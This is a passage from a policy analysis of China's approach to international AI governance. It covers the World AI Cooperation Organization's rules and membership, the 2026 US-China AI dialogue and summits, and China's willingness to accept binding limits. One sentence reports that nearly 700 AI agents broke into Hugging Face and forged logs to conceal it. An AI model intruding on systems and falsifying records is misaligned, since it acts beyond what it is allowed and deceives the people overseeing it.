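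WAICO's Council makes decisions, and its Secretariat carries them out. The Council can decide only when two-thirds of its members are present. It seeks consensus first, but if every effort fails, two-thirds of the members present and voting can approve a proposal. If all 37 signatories joined, at least 25 would have to attend, and if only 25 attended and all of them voted, 17 could approve a proposal.

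China therefore has no formal veto, and the other members could in principle outvote it. This weakens the common claim that consensus rules would protect it from inspectors. China is protected mainly because WAICO's listed functions don't include inspection. It would also have considerable informal influence as the host and the member with by far the most advanced AI.

**Obligations and compliance.** The agreement is legally a treaty, but it is not enforceable. The only specific duty Magliveras discusses is paying annual contributions. None of the provisions he describes requires members to report on their AI systems, limit what their companies build or admit inspectors, and none sets penalties for ignoring a Council decision.

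WAICO's Council will set members' contributions using the classes of the Universal Postal Union, the UN's postal agency, which has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. It may also consider each member's ability to pay. WAICO can earn money from its projects and accept donations from governments, companies and individuals, as long as the Council approves and the money does not distort the organisation's aims. Under these rules a Chinese AI company could apparently help to fund an organisation that puts governments in touch with AI suppliers. The Council's members will have to decide whether that counts as a distortion.

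Any state may apply to join, and the Council approves applications. A member can leave by giving at least a year's written notice, though it must still pay what it owes. The notice period is long for a body with so few duties, but China could still leave easily if other members tried to impose something it disliked.

The agreement takes effect once three states have ratified it, and no state appears to have announced a ratification by early December 2026. Magliveras worries that WAICO could begin work with only three members and then fail to grow. With three members, two could hold a meeting, but both would have to agree for any decision to pass. A low threshold suits a government that wants an organisation running quickly. A treaty meant to restrain powerful states would more likely take effect only after the important ones had joined, so that early members did not bind themselves alone.

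### Could a forum become an enforceable treaty?

Institutions that start with few powers sometimes acquire more. The ozone treaties are an example. In the Vienna Convention of 1985, governments promised to cooperate on research and exchange information, but did not agree to cut any particular chemical. In the Montreal Protocol two years later, industrialised countries agreed to halve their use of the main ozone-destroying chemicals by the end of the century, and members agreed to restrict trade with countries that stayed out. Members later replaced the cuts with phase-outs, set up a procedure for states that missed their targets, and created a fund to help developing countries comply.

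Huang would like WAICO to develop along these lines. He proposes a framework convention followed by protocols, so that members' duties could grow as they agreed on more. His model is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), because it promotes nuclear technology while inspecting how states use it. His version of WAICO would monitor compliance with safety standards and have a facility to evaluate the most advanced models.

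Magliveras suggests that WAICO could produce legally binding principles and guidelines without a new treaty, and that the UN might then have to take them into account. The Council can create subsidiary bodies, so it could start with a modest one, such as a working group on reporting AI accidents. WAICO could be useful even without binding rules. Blablová cites studies finding that the safeguards on some leading Chinese models are easier to bypass than those on comparable Western ones, and she thinks WAICO could help by encouraging stricter testing.

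None of WAICO's published aims suggests limits on AI or inspections. By contrast, the Vienna Convention's drafters had a specific harm in mind and included a procedure for adopting protocols, and the IAEA's founding statute authorised safeguards, the agency's term for checks that nuclear material is not going into weapons. WAICO's nearest equivalent is its role in aligning members' governance rules, but Magliveras identifies no article that would let the Council impose such rules on a member that objected.

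WAICO's membership is a bigger obstacle. The United States was a leading producer of ozone-destroying chemicals and helped push for the Montreal Protocol, but it is not a member of WAICO, and most members have little advanced AI to inspect. If the Council adopted a binding limit on the most powerful models, the limit would apply almost entirely to Chinese companies and would not bind American ones. Any Chinese government would have little reason to accept that, even if it favored enforcement in general.

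For the same reason, WAICO's lack of enforcement is weaker evidence of China's preferences than it first appears. Even if China badly wanted a treaty with the United States that included inspections, it would probably still have created WAICO without inspectors. Better evidence would come from measures that would burden China little even if the United States stayed out. The agreement could have required members to report serious AI accidents to one another, or provided for a later protocol on the most advanced systems that would take effect only if the United States joined. Magliveras reports neither. Their absence modestly supports the view that China wants forums without enforcement, but the drafters may have left out difficult subjects to get more signatures.

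### How far WAICO reaches

Besides China, the 29 founding signatories include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and South Africa. Eight more states signed later, Dominica on July 30 and Brunei, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam on July 31, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). SESEC describes the eight as having acceded, but they signed by the July 31 deadline that Georgia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs gives in *Georgian Ambassador Signs Agreement* (2026).

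Of the 37 signatories, 16 are in Asia, 13 in Africa, five in Latin America and the Caribbean, and three in Europe. SESEC cites a Chinese estimate that the signatories together cover nearly half of the world's land and people. China alone accounts for about 1.4 billion of those people.

No G7 member or EU state has signed on to WAICO. South Korea, India, Singapore and most African countries have also stayed out. By contrast, Britain, France, Germany and Italy were among the founders of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China launched in 2015. The bank offered those countries contracts and a share in lending decisions. WAICO has less to offer a country that already has access to advanced AI.

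India's absence is a particular problem for an organisation that claims to represent developing countries. Hárs attributes it partly to Pakistan's membership and partly to India's interest in European regulation. Geopolitechs' *AI in Council of Heads of State of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization* shows the same division. It reproduces a declaration on AI by the leaders of a security group that China helped to found. The declaration names nine states, all of which have signed the WAICO agreement. It does not name India, which also belongs to the group.

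Kendra Schaefer, who directs technology policy research at the consultancy Trivium China, is also doubtful about WAICO. In DigiChina's specialist forum *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, she describes it as a bid to compete with the United States on AI governance and to move developing countries onto Chinese technology. She thinks the offer is more attractive than most, because many of these countries cannot afford the best American models and dislike following rules that others wrote. But she says China's earlier attempts to build technology governance bodies have not been particularly successful. She wants to see a broader range of countries sign before she believes WAICO is gaining ground.

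The eight later signatures probably do not meet her test. They added some geographical variety, but none came from a leading AI developer or a large Western economy.

It is also unclear how much the signatures mean. Hárs argues that heavily indebted countries such as Kenya and Ethiopia had little choice but to return China's earlier favours by signing. That may be too strong, since many other African countries that owe China money did not sign. *Ethiopia Joins World AI Cooperation Organization as Founding Member* (Addamah, 2026) reports that Ethiopia's technology ministry explained the decision by citing the country's commitment to AI and its wish for stronger partnerships. A government can sign for those reasons without supporting China's views on sovereignty, and it can keep buying American AI.

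Basu, writing two months before the signing, found that developing countries had used Chinese products and attended Chinese seminars without endorsing the institutions that Beijing proposed. The 37 signatures have made part of that finding out of date. But he still seems right that most of these governments want to deal with China, Europe and the United States at once, and that many see some value in human rights safeguards as well as in state control.

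Blablová doubts that WAICO has added much so far. She calls it mostly a "container" for work that China already does with individual countries, and says it is vague in the same way as other recent Chinese initiatives. At the launch, Xi promised training, regional cooperation centres and an AI system for weather warnings, all of which China could provide without a new organisation. António Guterres attended, and Xinhua quoted him calling WAICO a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative, though Hárs notes that he did not explicitly endorse it.

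Some of China's policies make its promises of equality harder to believe. Johanna Costigan, an editor at DigiChina, gives the example of Taiwan, which is building a language model in traditional Chinese characters and the languages of its ethnic minorities to reduce its dependence on Chinese models. She writes that it is hard to imagine Beijing supporting that project, despite its calls for respect for other cultures. She also thinks China's claim to be a developing country becomes less convincing as its economic power grows.

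The forum reading is about what China wants, so it can be correct even if WAICO disappoints. China may not need WAICO to gain many more members. Caster argues that WAICO can be useful without replacing existing bodies, because its members can become used to Chinese approaches there and promote them in more influential bodies. A few dozen friendly governments could be enough for that. But they could do little to slow an American company, so China would still have to deal with Washington to get limits on American AI.

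## The case that China would rather settle matters directly with the United States

If Washington alone can limit American AI, China might do better to bargain with it directly and treat the forums as secondary. On the direct-deal reading, Chinese leaders praise the UN and WAICO to stay on good terms with other countries, but would rather negotiate with one government than with 190 on the questions that most affect China's security. The worked example gives this preference some support, because China did better in a duopoly than under a treaty whenever an American breakout was unlikely.

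### What only Washington can offer

A UN majority cannot lift the American controls on chip exports. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) lists looser controls among Xi's main requests for his visit to Washington in September.

The United States is also the only country whose AI is ahead of China's. Chinese officials see it as the main source of AI safety threats, according to ChinaTechNews' *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). A recent example came in July, when nearly 700 agents built on OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face and forged logs to hide it, according to Chen's *US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue* (2026). Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, told Chen that China had raised concerns about whether the United States regulates its most advanced models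 enough. WAICO's members can do nothing about American regulation, whereas the American government could order a company to shut a system down, or call Beijing to explain that an apparent attack was an accident.

A bilateral deal may be the only kind available while Trump is president, since he told the UN in September that the United States rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI. It should also be quicker to negotiate, because neither side has to satisfy India or France. Even so, the two governments held their first official AI talks in Geneva in May 2024 and did not hold another round for more than two years. China got WAICO from proposal to signature in less than half that time, but WAICO demands little of its members and leaves out the United States. A multilateral treaty that limited American companies would probably take much longer than a bilateral deal on the same subject.

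Direct talks also give China status. During the May summit, Bessent said that "the two AI superpowers" were going to start talking. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026) interprets such remarks as the first public American acknowledgement that China was a peer in AI. But equality on Bessent's terms would be mostly ceremonial. The paper also quotes him calling the Chinese "substantially behind us" and describing a plan to put American values into AI best practices and "roll those out to the world".

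### Why China refuses to be half of a G2

Trump called his meeting with Xi in South Korea in October 2025 a "G2", a term that the American economist Fred Bergsten popularised in the 2000s for joint leadership of the world economy by the United States and China. China had rejected the idea in 2009, when Wen Jiabao, then premier, told Barack Obama that China was still a developing country, that it would not align itself with any other power, and that all countries should decide global questions.

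Wang Yi gave similar reasons in March 2026, two months before Trump's visit to Beijing. According to *Wang Yi* (2026), a summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, he said that the world has more than 190 countries and that many of them have always written its history together. He added that great-power rivalry had always brought disaster, and that China does not accept "the logic that the world can be run by major countries". The summary does not use the term "G2", but the Chinese business outlet Caixin reported the remarks under the headline *China's Top Diplomat Rejects 'G2' World Order Ahead of Trump's Planned Visit* (2026).

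Analysts usually add reasons that a foreign minister would not give, such as China's standing with developing countries. China has told these countries that AI belongs to everyone, and they make up most of WAICO's signatories. If Beijing agreed to manage the world with Washington, it would become one of the great powers it warns them about.

The other is that an American president who treated China as a partner in running the world would expect it to share the work. In May, both leaders called for the reopening of the Strait of Hormuz, the oil route that the war between the United States and Iran had disrupted. A G2 partner might have to send ships there, for example, or put pressure on Iran, which has signed the WAICO agreement. Wang did say that major countries should "shoulder more responsibilities", but on his terms China would choose which ones it took on.

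This is the main objection to the direct-deal reading, but it is weaker than it looks because a government that wanted a duopoly would have the same reasons to refuse the name. It could get the benefits of private talks without offending anyone. Chinese officials also claim a special role for the two countries when it suits them. In May, Guo Jiakun called China and the United States "two leading AI powers" that needed to work together on governing AI. Wang himself said in October that the two countries should discuss rules and standards for the whole world. His remarks in March are good evidence that China will not accept the name, but it might still accept a two-power arrangement.

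### The May summit in Beijing

After Trump's visit to Beijing from May 13 to 15, the White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026). It covers aircraft, farm goods, rare earths and two new boards for trade and investment, but does not mention AI.

The Chinese government announced the AI dialogue four days after Trump left. Guo, answering a question at a press briefing, said the two leaders had held "constructive exchanges" on AI and agreed on talks between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

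American officials had confirmed the talks only informally, in television interviews quoted in Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. Trump told Fox News that he and Xi had discussed guardrails, but that it was hard to agree on any "when we are competing with each other". Bessent was more definite, telling CNBC that the two governments would set up a protocol on best practices to keep the most powerful models away from "non-state actors" such as terrorists and criminals.

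China put the dialogue on the official record when the United States had not. This fits the view that China would rather deal directly with the United States, though agreeing to talk commits China to very little.

### Was Beijing slow to talk?

In May, Bessent said that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, according to Quartz (2026), but they began after about eighteen weeks. In July, a person familiar with the plans said that China needed another month to work out which ministries should send officials.

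American officials wanted at least one round of talks devoted to AI before Xi's visit in September, and a joint working group of technical experts with the authority to negotiate, ChinaTechNews reports. They got neither before the summit. Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, discussed AI on September 20 during trade talks in New York. Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covers the AI discussion in a single sentence at the end. China's commerce ministry nonetheless called the discussion the two countries' first dialogue on AI, presumably meaning the first since Trump returned to office.

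Some of the delay may reflect China's reluctance. ChinaTechNews reports that China has long resisted bilateral negotiations in areas where it thinks it is behind, and that it has often asked for looser chip controls as a condition for discussing AI. An adviser to the Chinese government suggested that this condition may be fading, because Chinese companies have released a series of impressive models since April.

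But Washington was also partly responsible. The second round of the earlier dialogue never took place after Trump returned to office, and Geopolitechs describes the American government as lukewarm about it. In early September, three people familiar with the preparations told Chen that Chinese officials had repeatedly stressed that the talks were important and saw them as a major result for the summit. The US Treasury, by contrast, said that the two sides "may meet in October", after Xi's visit.

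China also had an organisational problem. Several agencies oversee AI there, but in 2024 the foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania led the Chinese side, and it was the wrong body for a detailed discussion of how to test models. Weeks before the New York talks, Chinese officials were still considering whether He or Ding Xuexiang, a member of the party's top leadership who coordinates technology policy, should lead. The American side faces a similar problem. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that the leaders' endorsement will produce "a channel rather than a process" unless there are agencies able to evaluate models and act on the results.

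The delay is therefore weak evidence about what China wants. A lack of clear Chinese aims for the talks would be stronger evidence, and there is some sign of that. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, writes that China has asked for substantive technical discussions but has not published a clear agenda, so the United States has shaped many of the proposed topics. Xiao Qian is deputy director of a security centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing and supports the dialogue, so this is not a hostile account. A government that hoped to settle the main questions with Washington would normally bring its own terms.

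China might have terms that it is keeping private. Neither government wants to look like the one asking. Bessent said China was interested in guardrails because the United States was ahead, while Chinese commentators said Washington had sought the talks because it feared losing its lead, according to Asia Times (2026). If China had published a list of requests, it would have undercut the commentators' account.

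China's preference for technical talks is also ambiguous. In 2024 the Americans wanted to discuss technical matters and the Chinese wanted a broader conversation, which is partly why that dialogue failed. By July 2026 China was asking for technical talks and trying to avoid political ones. It may now want practical results, but officials can also compare testing methods for years without accepting any limits.

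### The September summit in Washington

Trump and Xi described their AI discussions differently even before they had finished. On September 24 Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, that he wanted to "leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. Hours later Xi, standing beside him, said that AI must always remain under human control. Roytburg points out that this let Beijing appear responsible about AI while Trump claimed that China shared his hands-off approach.

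The two governments' written accounts were closer to each other. The White House published a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), late on September 25, and China published its own the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* quotes their passages on the AI dialogue and the incident channel, which are nearly identical. The White House wrote that the next exchange would happen "by November 2026", while the Chinese government wrote "in November 2026".

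*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call AI "super intelligence". The Chinese text calls it AI throughout. The difference in wording matters little in itself, but it is a reminder that one government's account of an agreement may include things the other would not endorse.

China said the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on preventing military crises and communicating during them, according to *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, told the AP that such mechanisms suggested an effort to make the relationship's stability more durable than personal diplomacy could make it.

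Neither government announced the working group that American officials had wanted. Before the summit, Jiang Tianjiao, an AI expert at Fudan University, had told ChinaTechNews that he was not optimistic about anything beyond a statement of principles, and that further progress might need "some accident or crisis".

### The November summit in Shenzhen

In a speech on November 10, Bessent said that the next meeting would advance the new dialogue and that he expected the two sides to share how they test advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

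Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on November 19, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the AI dialogue that month, or any results on testing. The leaders' conversation may have counted as the November exchange.

The best-known result comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC. He said that he and Xi had discussed the technology and thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Although the headline calls this an agreement, Trump described only a shared opinion and named no specific guardrails.

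A day later, Bessent described a more specific understanding on military AI, but he gave two versions of it in the same interview, which AsiaOne quotes. In the first, humans would be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the second, no "major military operation" would begin without a human. A drone that chose and attacked a single target by itself would break the first rule but probably not the second. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

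Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) gives the Chinese account of the meeting and mentions neither the guardrails nor the military understanding. In it, Xi calls on the two countries to coordinate against AI's security risks and to make sure AI "always remains under human control". That is compatible with what Bessent described, but Xi had said almost the same thing in Washington in September and to an international audience in Shanghai in July, so it is hard to read as a new promise to the United States.

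The gap has a few possible explanations. Bessent may have described a general remark by Xi as an agreement, because he counted it among the trip's major achievements. Xi may have agreed but preferred not to publicise a bilateral rule on weapons while China was telling other countries that everyone should write the rules. Or Chinese officials may have wanted to settle the wording first. The second explanation would support the view that China prefers a direct deal, but no public evidence favours it over the others.

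The summit did not bring China looser chip controls, a concession that only Washington can make. Three days earlier, the American government had tightened the controls and extended them to overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes an unusually warm meeting that left these disputes unresolved. Trump told Xi that there would never be a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". That would worry a Chinese official considering a deal meant to last for decades, since Trump's term ends in January 2029.

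### A hotline is easier than a rule

The incident channel is the most concrete result of the three summits, but it is poor evidence that China prefers a direct deal with the United States, because China would want such a channel whatever its wider aims. Xiao describes how an AI system could malfunction and disrupt another country's networks, and how that country might mistake this for an attack and have very little time to decide how to respond. A phone call could clear up the mistake and prevent a war. The channel would not limit what Chinese companies build or let foreigners into their data centres, so a government that opposed all limits and inspections could still accept it. A government that hoped for a treaty among many states could see it as a first step.

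The Cold War offers a precedent. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in June 1963 without committing themselves to running the world as a pair. That summer they also negotiated a partial nuclear test ban with Britain and then opened it to other countries.

The AI channel's usefulness is uncertain. Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would have to tell the other. China has also been unwilling to use such channels at tense moments. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

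Joint rule-making would be much better evidence that China prefers a direct deal. The two governments might agree on tests that a model must pass before release, or on a ceiling for its capabilities, and then expect other countries to follow. Xiao suggests modest first steps, such as lists of critical infrastructure that neither side's AI should attack and voluntary "negative lists" of unacceptable AI-enabled cyber activities. If Beijing proposed such lists to Washington and did not take them to the UN or WAICO, the case for a Chinese preference for direct dealing would be considerably stronger.

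The public evidence so far that China wants to settle matters directly with the United States is thin. The strongest evidence is Wang's statement in October, but he did not say what the rules should contain. The military understanding comes closest to a rule, but its details come from an American official. China did side with the United States on AI regulation in early September, when it signed the Carolina Principles at a G20 meeting. Chen describes the text as an agreement meant to discourage AI-specific regulation. Signing it suggests that Beijing will accommodate Washington, but the accommodation in this case was on having fewer rules.

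China also has a reason to be wary of writing rules with the country that restricts its access to chips. According to Thorbecke's *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster warned before the talks that safety discussions could become another attempt to contain China's technological rise. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University, who has taken part in unofficial talks with Americans, put it more gently, saying that China probably hoped the United States would distinguish between "AI governance and technological containment" (Republic World, *Trump–Xi Summit Puts AI Rivalry in Spotlight Amid Mythos Model Shockwaves*). A blog linked to state media has insisted that any limits on the most advanced AI apply equally to Chinese and American models.

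## The case that China will accept no binding limit while it is catching up

A limit that applies equally to Chinese and American models can still favour the United States if it takes effect while American companies are ahead. According to this argument, China will therefore refuse every binding limit for now, whether Washington proposes it privately or the UN proposes it to everyone.

### Why second place would be hard to accept

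In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a temporary pause can appeal much less to the side that is behind. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 shows how terms that keep one side behind can go wrong. It allowed Japan three tons of battleships for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan gave notice that it would leave. China's leaders could expect similar criticism if they signed away the chance of catching up in AI.

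By accepting a binding limit, China's leaders would also be giving up goals they have announced. In 2017 the government set out to make China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. China's armed forces are preparing for what they call "intelligentised" warfare, in which AI supports command, weapons and logistics. A treaty could exempt military AI, but then each side would worry about what AI systems the other's military was training.

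By contrast, China gives up little by calling for cooperation. China gains time if the United States agrees to slow down, and the United States looks reckless if it refuses. For example, The Next Web's *China pitches free AI for the developing world* (2026) describes how Wang Yi's invitation to join WAICO came while the G7 was discussing which "trusted partners" should have access to American models. The contrast flattered China. But no American company appears to have slowed down because China asked, so the benefit so far has been to China's reputation.

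### Targets and money

The 15th Five-Year Plan sets China's priorities for 2026 to 2030. It is the first since the United States restricted chip exports, according to DigiChina's *Forum: Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan*. In the English text in EUCLERA's *Outline of the 15th Five-Year Plan (2026-2030)*, the plan warns that "hegemony and power politics pose greater threats" and promises to "secure strategic initiative in fierce international competition". One of the plan's eighteen parts covers technological self-reliance.

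The AI Plus Initiative is a separate programme to spread AI through the economy, public services and government. The State Council, China's cabinet, set it out in *Opinions on Deepening the Implementation of the "Artificial Intelligence+" Initiative* (2025). The table combines its targets with those of the Five-Year Plan, as summarised by the IEA's *15th Five Year Plan* and Tech Jacks Solutions. It also includes a target from a later manufacturing policy, translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University.

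| | Target | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| **Core digital industries** | 12.5% of GDP by 2030, up from just over 10.5% | Five-Year Plan |
| **Research and development** | Spending growth of more than 7% a year | Five-Year Plan |
| **Use of AI agents and smart devices** | Above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030 | AI Plus |
| **Large models in manufacturing** | Deep use of three to five general-purpose models | AI Plus manufacturing policy |

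The AI Plus targets are mostly about using AI, and China could meet them with models that already exist. A treaty that capped only the most powerful new models would leave much of the programme intact, but a cap on the number of chips would do more damage, because companies need chips to run models as well as to train them.

The State Council promises support for AI chips and very large computing clusters, along with more state finance, but gives no amount. The best-known figure for state support is from 2024, when the government and state banks set up the third phase of a national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Chinese chips are now good enough for some large projects. In June 2026 the delivery company Meituan released a model with 1.6 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and Trivium China (2026) reports that Meituan trained it entirely on more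 than 50,000 domestic AI chips. As such projects succeed, China needs American chips less, and Washington has less to offer in return for a limit.

### Why China gives models away

Many of China's leading companies publish open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. State broadcaster CGTN (2026) puts total downloads of Chinese open models above 10 billion, though that count probably includes many repeated downloads by the same users.

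Chip shortages are part of the reason Chinese developers release open-weight models. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) points out that Chinese start-ups struggle to serve customers and train their next models with the same limited hardware. If users run a model on their own machines, the developer gains attention, investors and recruits with fewer chips. BOFIT (2026), a Bank of Finland research institute, adds that export restrictions pushed Chinese developers to make their models more efficient and to gain more users.

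The government benefits too. Webster argues that cheap Chinese models give Beijing a way to respond to the chip controls by undercutting American companies' high prices. In DigiChina's forum on Xi's July speech, Kendra Schaefer calls the popularity of these models a rare chance to make other countries dependent on Chinese technology.

This strategy gives China more to lose from some treaties. Nobody can recall a model once people have copied it, so a rule that kept powerful models away from criminals would probably have to restrict open release. American companies that already keep their best models closed would lose much less. But open release looks more like a strategy for winning customers and influence from second place than part of a simple race for a decisive advantage, because American developers can study the published models.

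### Investment and bargaining

This investment does not show that China would refuse a limit. A government that hoped to negotiate would also want strong AI companies and its own chips, because they would improve its terms and protect it if the talks failed. In 1979, for example, NATO decided to station new American missiles in Europe while offering the Soviet Union talks on limiting them. A 1987 treaty eliminated those missiles and their Soviet counterparts.

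Suppose an observer thinks China is equally likely to refuse every limit or to accept some. If a government that would refuse every limit would invest this heavily 95% of the time, and one that would accept some would do so 90% of the time, the investment should raise the observer's estimate of refusal from 50% to only about 51%. These percentages are invented, but the real gap is probably small. The Five-Year Plan itself combines self-reliance with diplomacy. It includes the global AI cooperation organisation that became WAICO, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *15th Five Year Plan (2026-2030) mentions artificial intelligence*.

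If China rejected a limit that left it room to catch up, that would be stronger evidence that it will accept no binding limit until it has done so. The United States does not appear to have offered such a limit.

### Limits that a follower could accept

One such limit is a ceiling above what anyone can build today. If American companies reached it in 12 months and Chinese companies in 18, the Americans would have to stop for six months while China caught up, and after that neither could go further. China would do better under the ceiling than under an immediate freeze, and it might even prefer the ceiling to an open race that it expected to lose.

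Even if both countries had equally capable models, the one with more chips would have an advantage because it could run more copies. A ceiling on the computing power used to train a model would favour developers who get more from each chip, which might suit Chinese companies. China would also need inspections to confirm that American companies had stopped during those six months, and it would have to accept the same inspections in return.

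An AI treaty could also bind American companies at once and Chinese companies later, much as the Montreal Protocol gave developing countries ten extra years before they had to reduce their use of ozone-destroying chemicals. If China's obligations began only when its models reached the American level, China would have a reason to hide its progress. A fixed date would avoid that problem, but China would have to accept the risk of still being behind when the date came. Most American officials would dislike either version.

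China could more easily accept limits that do not affect who is ahead. For example, both governments could ban the spread of AI tools for cyberattacks without slowing their companies' main work. If China signed a verified agreement of that kind while still behind, the claim that it will accept no binding limit while catching up would be wrong. The weaker claim that China refuses only limits on how capable its models can become could still be true.

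### Restraint at home

China already restrains its AI companies by law. *China's Strategy for Global AI Governance* (Qiao-Franco and van Beek, 2025) describes rules on recommendation algorithms from 2021, on deepfakes from 2022 and on generative AI from 2023. Breaking any of them can bring fines or other penalties. Companies must, for example, label synthetic content, and the 2023 rules require a security assessment before a company offers the Chinese public a generative AI service that could influence public opinion.

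The courts are adding to these duties. Yablonskaya's *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* reports that a new opinion from the Supreme People's Court makes providers of generative AI software liable for harm only if they were at fault. But under the official commentary, developers and providers owe more care when a system is more autonomous. The court applies a stricter standard to AI in physical machines.

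These rules are good evidence that Beijing won't let its companies do anything to catch up, but much weaker evidence that it would accept a treaty limit. Most restrict what a service may show or do, and none caps how capable a model may be. China can also relax its own rules whenever it likes, which it could not do with a treaty. It has already put growth first at least once. The State Council planned to submit a general AI law to the legislature in 2023 and again in 2024, but Qiao-Franco and van Beek write that the law gave way to more pressing economic problems. They call the overall policy "prudent but accommodative".

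### Controls on what leaves the country

In July 2026, Reuters reported that the Ministry of Commerce had met Alibaba, ByteDance and the start-up Z.ai to discuss restricting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including open ones (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The report relies on three unnamed people, two of whom said the authorities were deeply worried that Washington might use Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities, against China. Reuters also reported that participants at a May meeting of Chinese legal experts proposed barring the most sensitive models from public release or keeping them inside China.

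The proposal that followed was milder. In MOFCOM's *Announcement No. 48* (2026), issued on October 16, the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to China's list of banned and restricted exports. They asked for comments by November 15 but required companies to register such exports immediately. The AI companies DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered by October 22, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

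The draft would ban exports of technology for AI-driven malicious code. Its restrictions would also cover models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *China restricts or bans exports of 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power* (2026). But the exceptions are large. A ministry spokesperson quoted in Xinhua's *Commerce ministry explains revision of the export catalogue* (Xie and Huang, 2026) said that companies could publish models openly under nearly automatic licences. Foreigners could also keep using Chinese models through apps and online services, and WAICO members would get easier terms for some kinds of cooperation.

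The proposal limits what foreigners can obtain but not what Chinese companies can build, so a government that refused every limit on its own progress could still adopt it. In the DigiChina forum, held before the draft appeared, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies said it was unclear whether talk of such controls came from fear of unsafe AI or fear of losing know-how, and the draft does not make this clear. If Beijing were very worried about either, it would hardly make open release so easy, since criminals and competitors can both download a published model. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), a column in The Straits Times, more convincingly explains the proposal as a way for Beijing to show that it can stop the flow of models if it chooses.

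The ban on malicious-code technology is the part that most weakens the claim that China will refuse every binding limit. The spokesperson justified it partly by citing the danger to "common human security" if criminals or other non-state groups obtained the technology. If the United States adopted a matching rule, the two countries would have the beginnings of a shared limit, although each would still have to check that the other enforced it.

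### Closer to the frontier

As Chinese models improve, Beijing could become either more or less willing to accept limits. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group makes the case for greater willingness in the DigiChina forum. She argues that when Chinese models were far behind, officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem and thought regulating their uses was enough. Now that the models are approaching the frontier, she says, China's leaders have a stronger incentive to take safety seriously, because they want other countries to see them as credible leaders and to buy Chinese AI.

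Lu's argument explains why Xi has begun to speak publicly about loss of control, but it does not show that China has an incentive to accept inspection. Lu leaves open whether the change is opportunistic and notes that China still asks little of the companies that build the underlying models.

Better Chinese models could also give Beijing a more direct reason for caution. Webster thinks officials might restrict open release if the models became a serious cyber threat to China itself. He thought they had not reached that point by August, and an American and British assessment had found recent Chinese models significantly behind in offensive cyber abilities. If a Chinese company closed this gap and released its model openly, attackers could use it against Chinese banks or power stations.

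A country with a better chance of winning the race has less reason to compromise. In Aarne and Petrie's model, an equal agreement is worth 1 to a laggard with a 20% chance of winning, and racing is worth 0.27. If that chance rises to 50%, racing is worth about 0.68. The laggard should still accept an equal agreement, but it would refuse one worth 0.5, which it would have accepted at 20%. But if experience with more powerful models convinced its leaders that the risk of catastrophe was 40% instead of 10%, racing would be worth 0.45, and they should accept the weaker deal again.

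So catching up would make China demand better terms unless its leaders also became much more afraid of the technology. Its behaviour would also depend on what its leaders count as having caught up. Chinese companies could match the best American models years before China matched American chip production, and a government that cared mainly about chips could keep refusing limits in the meantime. The catch-up reading helps predict China's behaviour only if its supporters specify in advance which gap has to close.

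## What China's public statements can and cannot show

Supporters of all four readings can quote Chinese officials. People who think China wants a treaty can cite Xi's call in July 2026 for measures to "forestall loss of control". Two months later, when the heads of American AI companies asked for a slowdown, the foreign ministry complained of "fear-mongering", and people who think China is playing for time can cite that. How much either statement should count depends on who spoke and to whom, what the Chinese words mean, what the speaker left out, and whether China gave anything up by saying it.

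### Authority, audience and cost

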